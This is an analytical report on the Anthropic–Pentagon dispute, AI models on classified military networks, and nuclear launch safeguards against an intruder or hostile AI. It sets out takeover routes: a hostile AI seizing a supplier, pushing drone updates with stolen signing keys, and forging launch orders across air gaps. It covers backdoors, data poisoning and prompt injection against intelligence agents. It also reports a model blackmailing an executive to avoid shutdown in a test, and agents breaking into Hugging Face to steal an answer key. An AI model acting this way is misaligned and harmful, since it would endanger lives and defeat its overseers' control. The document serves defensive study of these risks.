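On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain government contracts.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of a war. A memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. This was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according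 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had no way to do what Michael feared. Once it hands over a finished model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it to do. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The two bans existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

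On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for that criticism. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here."

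Hegseth had also used a second law, under which challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had noted that in one such case a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority held that the law does not require bad intent, and it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

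Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now use the law to coerce its suppliers. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

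The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. The law before the California court covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about motive. The appeals judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views.

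The second designation therefore remains in force, but Lin has set aside the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

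Both sides have a point on the technical question, because Anthropic seems to have no control over a model already running on the Pentagon's machines but does influence the next one. A supplier has far more power over a model that customers reach through the supplier's own service. Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt that in June 2026 Anthropic shut down access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US government had placed export controls on them. The shutdown shows that this kind of access can end abruptly.

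A model trained to refuse certain tasks would deny the military its use for them, but the Pentagon's testers would probably discover this before installing it. A hidden loyalty would be more dangerous, because it could give someone else control and, like a malicious circuit, might pass the tests. Changing suppliers would not remove this risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas put aside the worry about a real-time kill switch during the appeal hearing and stressed that the model was unpredictable. Every frontier model the Pentagon could buy instead is also unpredictable.

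### If a hostile AI controlled a supplier

A hostile AI that took over a supplier would gain whatever power the supplier had over the armed forces that use its products. If it controlled a satellite network, it could cut off one army and leave its enemy connected, or threaten to do so unless a government met its demands. A company usually has to consider its customers, its staff and the courts before doing this. The AI might not care about any of them, and if it already ran the network, it might not need an engineer to cut the connection.

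Most of these powers would still only stop weapons, not control them. They also weaken with use, because a cut-off gives every other customer a reason to look for another supplier. And governments can send police to a control centre or take over a factory in response. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.

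Software updates are the most likely way to go from disabling weapons to controlling them, particularly for drones. An F-35 with corrupted software would still need a pilot, who could refuse to attack, but an armed drone that chooses its own targets has no pilot. If thousands of these drones installed new software automatically, a hostile AI with the supplier's signing keys could change their targets before their owners launched them. An owner can make this much harder by requiring its own signature on every update and testing each one on a few drones first. These checks take time, though, and commanders will be tempted to skip them in a war where drone software may change every few weeks.

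## What can AI models do on classified military networks?

If a military had already installed a hostile AI, the AI would not need to subvert a supplier or cross an air gap. US forces now run frontier models from several companies on networks that carry secret information, and they used at least two of these models in the war with Iran. As far as outsiders can tell, the models read and summarise information and make recommendations, while people still give the orders.

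### Which models run where

Most military users know AI through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025, mainly for office work. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon cleared ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, gives a higher figure. A weekly count can't exceed the total number of users, so officials must be counting in different ways.

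Claude was the first AI model on the military's separate classified networks. For a time the Pentagon relied on it alone, which Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since called a mistake. In May 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced replacements. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They may deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" at Impact Level 6, which covers secret information, and at Impact Level 7, which is more sensitive. An article from Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that Google's contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

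These agreements permit many uses, but they don't show which models are actually running. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September, and that the rest was due to follow within weeks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that users of one classified system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Mazol still described extending frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a future step for the Pentagon. So the classified rollout is probably real but much smaller than GenAI.mil.

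Michael was describing the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access to the system on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

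### Strikes on Iran

In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 over 38 days.

Claude was part of Maven at the time. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. A senior Pentagon official later said that US forces had also used Grok in the strikes, according to a Turkish news report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

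It is hard to know how much the language models contributed. In the first week of the war, the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Planners had probably chosen many of the targets long before February, and Maven also contains older software that recognises objects in images. Nobody has published how many of Claude's suggestions were new or how many the planners rejected. The 1,000 strikes are evidence that the system is fast, but without those figures we can infer little about the influence of any one model within it.

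### China and other states

Much less is known about other countries. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on a freely available model from the American company Meta. Reuters later found Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese model. This evidence suggests strong interest, but it doesn't show what AI runs on China's classified networks or what it can access.

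NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. The Associated Press reported the same year that Israel's military had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, partly to help process intercepted conversations.

A military or its allies can also use a commercial model outside classified networks, without an agreement with its developer. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

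### A ladder of access

What a hostile model could do depends on what its users have connected it to. The table lists the possible kinds of access in rough order of danger and shows where the known American uses fall.

| Access | Known use | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | GenAI.mil for unclassified files; several models on secret networks | Which secret collections each model can search |
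| Summarising | Maven, for commanders and intelligence staff | How often officers read only the summary |
| Recommending | Maven with Claude, which proposed and ranked targets in Iran | How often people reject a recommendation |
| Drafting orders | Routine paperwork | Whether a model has drafted a strike order |
| Calling software tools | Agents that search intelligence and operational systems | Whether they can change records or only read them |
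| Tasking sensors | None confirmed | Whether an agent can redirect a satellite or drone |
| Directing weapons | None confirmed | Results of any secret experiments |

A model that can only read and summarise could mislead its users or leak what it reads. One that recommends targets could get people killed, but only by deceiving someone with the authority to order a strike. Taking control of military systems becomes possible when a model's output reaches a machine without a person in between.

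The Pentagon is now working in the middle of this ladder. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks through other software) for its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This limit is important, but how much it rules out depends on what counts as selecting. If an agent narrows 300 possible targets to three for a commander, it has already done most of the selection.

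The Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for drone swarms that obey spoken commands, and SpaceX and Anthropic both reportedly made pitches, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The article also examines OpenAI's promise to keep its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. This restriction prevents a model from flying a drone whose radio link is jammed, but a model in the cloud could still send orders to drones with a working link, unless the contract forbade it or the network blocked it.

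### Why an employed model is not like an intruder

A model the military has installed already has credentials, and its users expect it to read files and write responses, so its misconduct would be harder to notice than an intruder's. The NSA found the agent.btz worm because it sent unexpected messages, but a recommendation from Maven would look normal even if it were sabotage.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) compares AI models on classified networks with human insiders like Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who sold secrets to Moscow for two decades. The US government screens and monitors people with access to secrets, but most of its rules define an insider as a person. The paper calls this a coverage gap and concludes that a model might pose a greater danger than a human employee because nobody has to vet it in the same way.

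Hanssen was also only one man, whereas many units may run a model with the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves). A hidden fault in those weights would be present in every copy. Copies on separate networks couldn't communicate, but they could all change their behaviour on the same date. The danger grows as the military relies on fewer systems. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

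Using several companies' models should help, since a fault in Grok's weights would not be in ChatGPT's. It helps less if the fault came from internet text that all the companies trained on.

### How an employed model could become hostile

Training may give a model aims that nobody intended. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, models acting as an email agent at a fictional company learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials, and models from other companies did so at similar rates. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and all of these models are now old. Pistillo and colleagues list this experiment alongside tests in which models lied, sabotaged work or tried to gain extra access, but caution that deployed models won't necessarily behave as they do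 in tests.

In a more recent incident, which was not staged, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key, according to The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026). Their goal seems to have been to do well on a test, not to gain power. A model on a military network could also do harm without seeking power if it put too much weight on the number of targets it found or on its users' approval.

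An insider at an AI company could also plant a hidden loyalty, so that the model works normally for its users until a secret trigger appears and then acts for someone else. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a simple backdoor of this kind in 2024. Their model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the model against examples of misconduct mostly made it better at hiding the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later used such a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, but a backdoor planted by a skilled saboteur may be harder to find than one the researchers made themselves.

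How much inspectors can see of a model strongly affects whether they find a hidden aim. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with such an aim. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the aim, but the team that could only converse with it did not. A military that buys a finished model probably has a level of access between these two, because it may run the weights on its own machines but is unlikely to have all the training data.

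Some of the Pentagon's requests could make a disloyal person more dangerous. It wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Soldiers need tools that will discuss weapons, but such a model will also rarely refuse someone using a general's stolen login.

Poisoning a model's training data requires no insider. In October 2025 Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, working with the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in every model they tested. The largest model was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, so adding more clean data did not dilute the poison. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and all of them were far smaller than frontier models. It is much less clear whether a few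 hundred documents could plant something as complicated as a loyalty. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that developers have used Pentagon data to fine-tune a model, so an attacker could also poison the military's own files.

Finally, even a perfectly loyal model may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. In 2025 the security company Aim showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything, a flaw Microsoft fixed. In a public contest the same year, attackers made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Newer models resist better, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

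Intelligence work is unusually exposed to this attack because the enemy writes much of the material. An agent that scans intercepted messages, captured laptops and foreign websites reads text by people who want to mislead it and can leave documents where they expect American forces to find them. But they couldn't see how the model responded. This attack is probably the most accessible way for an outsider, including an AI, to subvert a military model.

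### Limits on a hostile model

Most of these tools have no link to a weapon, and many have little access to anything else. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The Pentagon, however, says staff have created more than 100,000 agents on the portal. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though permissions may differ between offices. Given the complaint, the number of users shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much the tools can access.

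Separate networks limit the damage too. A model on a secret network can't easily send its own weights to the internet or take orders from a copy outside, and the hidden email that worked on Copilot would have nowhere to send the data. But the separation also means that the people who know a model best may never learn that it has misbehaved.

The Pentagon can keep logs and have people or other models read them. Pistillo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring that blocks harmful actions as they happen, tests before deployment that try to provoke misconduct, and further controls for models that get past both. Monitoring works only if someone keeps track of what is running. A defence intelligence security official said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026)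 says that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Such controls may be easier to add early. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that once a system is in the field, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed.

Human review is the last of these protections. According to one anonymous source, quoted second-hand in Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon*, the Pentagon told staff not to use generative AI for targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation". A hostile model that can only make recommendations would have some of a commander's power if reviewers approved nearly everything, but could do little harm if they caught the bad recommendations.

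### Over-trust in recommendations

People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it affects experts as well as novices. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among the least experienced and 46 percent among the most experienced.

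Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran an experiment with a more military task, in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an AI. Those who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary adults, so trained officers may do better. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often Maven's users accept a wrong recommendation.

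The pace of the Iran campaign, a thousand targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, gives some reason for concern. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many reviewers can work at once and may have approved some targets weeks earlier. But Maven also reduces the number of reviewers. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people in an American corps using Maven in exercises could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

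In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Reviewers have little reason to slow down if, as former State Department official Steven Feldstein said, forces were deploying the systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

Superiors can add to the pressure to use AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not submit work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make people learn, and they may well learn to spot mistakes, but they may also come to treat AI output that agrees with their work as proof that the work is sound.

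DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that a person's position in a decision matters less than how much control the person keeps over the process. A military could measure that control by slipping known false targets in among those its reviewers check and counting how many they reject, much as airport security tests screeners with fake bombs. If the reviewers approve most of the false targets, they provide very little protection.

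### Failures that never become warnings

In August 2026 Omar Khursheed and the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued that AI failures in classified settings may never become public warnings. An accident can frighten governments into acting only if someone hears about it, and people who expect a dangerous AI to reveal itself often assume that smaller accidents will come first and have that effect.

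The Hugging Face incident became public because the victim was an outside company, but a model that misbehaved on a secret network would have no outside victim. Its users might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake, and those who could would break the law by telling a journalist. The Intercept had to sue to get even the contract records in which the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals.

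Even the officials who use these models can't fully explain their output, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from examining the decisions, according to Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The article suggests that Congress, the courts, inspectors general, government lawyers and whistleblowers could provide the missing checks. Some of them can see classified reports, but they would need to know what to ask for. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot project that uses AI to help manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the project grows, an AI might one day help decide which records of AI failures stay secret.

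Secrecy does not always last. The Pentagon acknowledged the agent.btz infection within two years, and much of what the public knows about Eligible Receiver came from documents the government later released. Officials who learn of a secret failure may also be alarmed enough to fix the system quietly. But within two years, other militaries and companies could have installed several newer models without knowing that an earlier one had failed.

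## What stands between an intruder and a nuclear launch?

Nuclear weapons must always fire when the right person orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the tension between these two requirements of NC3 the always/never dilemma. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue crew from using it, but it also stops a loyal crew whose code fails to arrive. Lewis and Tertrais explain in *The Finger on the Button* (2019) that a state tends to accept looser controls if it worries more about its weapons failing to fire when ordered than about unauthorized use.

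For much of the Cold War, the United States gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons without asking first, because it feared that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut communications. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the last such permission seems to have ended in 1992. It let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons against an attack, but only after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders. Today an intruder would have to get past controls that are mainly codes and people.

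### A launch from a silo

A president who wanted to launch land-based missiles would probably choose a strike plan from a short menu in the briefcase that a military aide carries. A card nicknamed the biscuit proves his identity to the Pentagon's command centre. Accounts differ on whether the defence secretary has to pass the order on. A Pentagon official told Congress in 2017 that the chain of command runs through the secretary. William Perry, a former defence secretary, says the order can go directly to commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it.

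The command centre would turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. The message contains the plan, the launch time and two kinds of code. Authenticating codes prove that the order comes from someone entitled to give it, and enabling codes unlock the missiles.

Launch officers work in pairs in underground capsules. When a message arrives, the two officers open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the officers enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. This counts as one vote, and a launch needs votes from two of the five capsules that control each squadron of 50 missiles. The missiles cannot be recalled after launch, and Knight-Boyle writes that they could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrived.

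An intruder might well get 150 characters across an air gap, since researchers have tested some covert radio signals that could carry that much in a second or two. Getting the codes would be far harder. A forged message without the authenticating codes wouldn't match the card in the safe. Without the enabling codes, even a crew that believed the message couldn't unlock the missiles. Disloyal officers would have the same problem, because they receive the enabling codes only with an order.

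The voting rule favours "always". A launch goes ahead even if the six officers in the other three capsules refuse. This protects the president's order against a mutiny, but it also means a forger would have to convince only four people. An airborne command post can also launch the missiles if the capsules are out of action, so an intruder could not prevent a launch just by cutting off the capsules.

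Presidents have sometimes lost the card. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and after the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, the FBI recovered his from a hospital bin. Someone who found the card would still have had to reach the command centre over an official line and sound like the president. AI can now imitate the president's voice, so preventing a false order depends more on the line, the card and whether the officers ask questions.

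### Submarines and bombers

A submarine receives its launch order by radio. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that fires the missiles, and four people reportedly have to take part in the launch. Many more crew members would know about the launch, because the submarine has to rise to launching depth and hold steady. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. For most of the Cold War, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders was physically able to launch anyway. The Pentagon did not finish fitting a coded control device to all the submarine missiles until 1997.

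Bombers are the slowest route to a nuclear launch. The United States took them off permanent alert in 1991 and keeps their nuclear weapons in guarded storage, so ground crews would need hours to load them. The aircrew would check the coded order and would need another code to unlock the weapons. Bombers can also turn back, which gives commanders time to discover that the order was forged.

### Other nuclear powers

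In practically every nuclear-armed state, one leader seems to have the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, according to Wellerstein (2020). States differ widely in who must help carry out the order and in how close they keep warheads to missiles. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as the countries known to have coded locks. For Pakistan, the public evidence is mostly the government's own claim, which the Daily Times' *Nuclear command and control* repeats. The table describes peacetime, and several entries are uncertain because governments keep the details secret.

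| Country | Who can order use | Who else must agree | Locks and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody | Coded locks; warheads on missiles, bomber weapons in storage |
| Russia | President | Unclear; the defence minister and chief of the general staff also have command briefcases | Coded locks; warheads on long-range missiles, most short-range weapons in storage |
| China | Chairman of the Central Military Commission | Unclear; possibly other party leaders | Locks unknown; warheads traditionally apart from missiles, but some now probably on them |
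| Britain | Prime minister | Nobody, though officers authenticate the order | No coded locks; warheads on submarine missiles |
| France | President | Nobody | Coded locks; warheads on submarine missiles |
| India | Political council under the prime minister | In principle, the council | Locks uncertain; warheads traditionally apart, with submarines a probable exception |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority under the prime minister | Other members, including military chiefs | Claims coded locks; warheads probably apart |

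Storing warheads separately from their missiles is a strong defence against an intruder on a network. Even if an AI took over every missile computer in such a force, the missiles would be unarmed until soldiers brought the warheads by truck. Britain relies much more on its crews. Until 1998 its air force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock, and its submarine officers need no code from outside to launch. An AI would have to convince those officers that the order was real, but it wouldn't also have to steal an enabling code.

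These protections weaken in a crisis, when a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles would probably join the two so that the weapons could survive an attack. Narang (2020), who studies the smaller nuclear powers, describes locks as a way to delay the people who hold the weapons until their leaders remove the controls, after which the crews can fire. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that delegating this ability to lower commanders early in a crisis endangers stability. The United States has a similar problem once a war starts. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president first approves a strike, and the danger is greater afterwards. An intruder who waited for a crisis would therefore face fewer obstacles than the table suggests.

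### Two people, a lock and a screening program

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the phrase can mean that two people must turn keys or enter halves of a code, that a second official must verify the order, or that separate chains of command control the launcher and the warhead.

Any of these would stop one officer who had gone mad, taken a bribe or given in to blackmail, but not two officers who conspired. They would also do little against a good forgery, because both officers compare the same message with the same card and would make the same mistake.

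A permissive action link is a lock built into the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the correct code. It protects mainly against theft and against crews acting without orders. Modern links allow only a few attempts. If a lock had a six-digit code and disabled the weapon after ten wrong guesses, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of arming it. But the lock accepts the correct code from anyone, so it would not stop someone who had stolen the code.

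The US personnel reliability program tries to ensure that the people who look after the codes are trustworthy. It also covers those who work with nuclear weapons and their control systems, and it sorts all these jobs into "critical" and "controlled" positions, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Screening continues for as long as someone has the job. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* lists loyalty, integrity, reliability and discretion among the qualities that the program keeps evaluating.

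In the early 1980s the government removed about 5,000 people a year from nuclear weapons jobs for drug, alcohol, psychological and other problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). That was between 4 and 5 percent of the more than 100,000 people the program covered at the time. By 1990 it covered about 66,500. There seems to be no comparable public total for recent years.

Herbert Abrams, the scientist who cited these removals, inferred that thousands of people with similar problems were still on duty at any given time. A Pentagon spokesman said the military was satisfied with the program. The removals fit both views, because either strict screening or an unhealthy workforce would produce many of them. Abrams's later *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* reports that drug use across the armed forces fell from 27 percent to 14 percent by 1985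 and then to 9 percent. But the program can still miss drug use. In 2018 the Associated Press revealed that airmen guarding missiles at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had been taking LSD off duty.

A hostile AI looking for human help could more easily bribe or blackmail an officer with secret debts or an addiction, so each justified removal makes recruitment a little harder. But the program, like the insider rules that Pistillo and colleagues criticised, screens only people, so an AI that drafted or checked nuclear messages would not have to pass it.

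### A genuine order from a deceived leader

None of these safeguards stops a genuine order from a deceived or coerced leader. The codes would be correct, the crews would be loyal and the locks would open as designed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the American system exists to remove obstacles to a president's order and does not require anyone to deliberate first.

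Former officials think people around the president would catch some bad orders. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, the officers' duty would be to say "we need more information". They would bring in advisers and lawyers, and would have to refuse an illegal order. They would have time for this because no missiles would be on the way.

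A president who believed that missiles were coming would have less than ten minutes to decide, and the officers might believe it too. Deception is therefore most dangerous when it creates an emergency, as a false warning would. By contrast, a president who was coerced, for example by a threat to their family, would know that the reasons given for the launch were false. An adviser might notice that something was wrong, but the launch crews would have no way to tell.

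The crews are not supposed to judge the president's reasons. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Its reaction makes sense if the greatest danger is a crew that hesitates over a valid order. But the rule also means that the last people who could stop a launch can check only who gave the order.

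### When the safeguards failed

People arguing about nuclear security often cite the locks on Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who became a leading critic of the nuclear command system, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. He said the codes stayed that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros.

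Outsiders can't settle the dispute. If Blair was right, the missiles were easier to use without authorisation throughout that period, because two crews together could have unlocked them without a code from headquarters. This would have helped an intruder much less, because the crews still controlled the keys and the capsules.

Blair also wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had discovered a gap in the defences of a radio transmitter in Maine. The transmitter sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic, and outside hackers could have taken control of it. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirmation from a second source. Blair relied on interviews with military officials, and no public document seems to confirm the details.

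If it is accurate, this is the most worrying of the five, because an intruder such as a hostile AI could have sent a message through a channel that crews trusted. The message would still have needed codes that matched the cards in the submarines' safes. But the Pentagon had not yet finished fitting the coded control devices, so some crews who believed a forged message could probably have launched without an enabling code. The Navy's solution addressed the problem well, because an intruder would then have had to break into two independent channels.

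In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads to a B-52, thinking the missiles carried dummies. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the error. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads were missing from storage. Nobody guarded them as nuclear weapons during that time, which made theft or an accident more likely. But the mistake brought the warheads no closer to detonation, because the crew had no order or codes and didn't know what they were carrying.

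On 23 October 2010, the launch crews at F. E. Warren lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes because of an incorrectly installed circuit card. The failure mainly made it less certain that the missiles could be launched when ordered, though the Air Force said it could still have launched them from the air. Blair worried that the crews, who were best placed to notice an attack, could not have seen whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles. Nobody has produced evidence that an intruder was involved. Blair reported that a later investigation found a weakness that could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have disabled the missiles without giving anyone control of them.

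In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, often by text message. Investigators, who found the cheating while looking into drug use, eventually implicated about 90 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. The cheating brought no weapon closer to launch, and many of the officers apparently cheated because their commanders expected perfect scores, not because they didn't know the material. But a two-person rule relies on officers to report colleagues who break the rules, and dozens of officers at Malmstrom had not reported the cheating.

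### RAND's finding on nuclear war

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its researchers examined several ways AI might lead to nuclear war and found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. RAND was assessing whether AI could kill everyone, not whether launch safeguards would hold.

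Michael Vermeer, a scientist, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how he, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to prove it wrong with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing people, not whether it would want to.

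RAND's conclusion on nuclear weapons depends heavily on whether anyone would survive. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive, because there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland and people live in too many places. An AI could therefore get past every safeguard and kill hundreds of millions of people without contradicting that conclusion.

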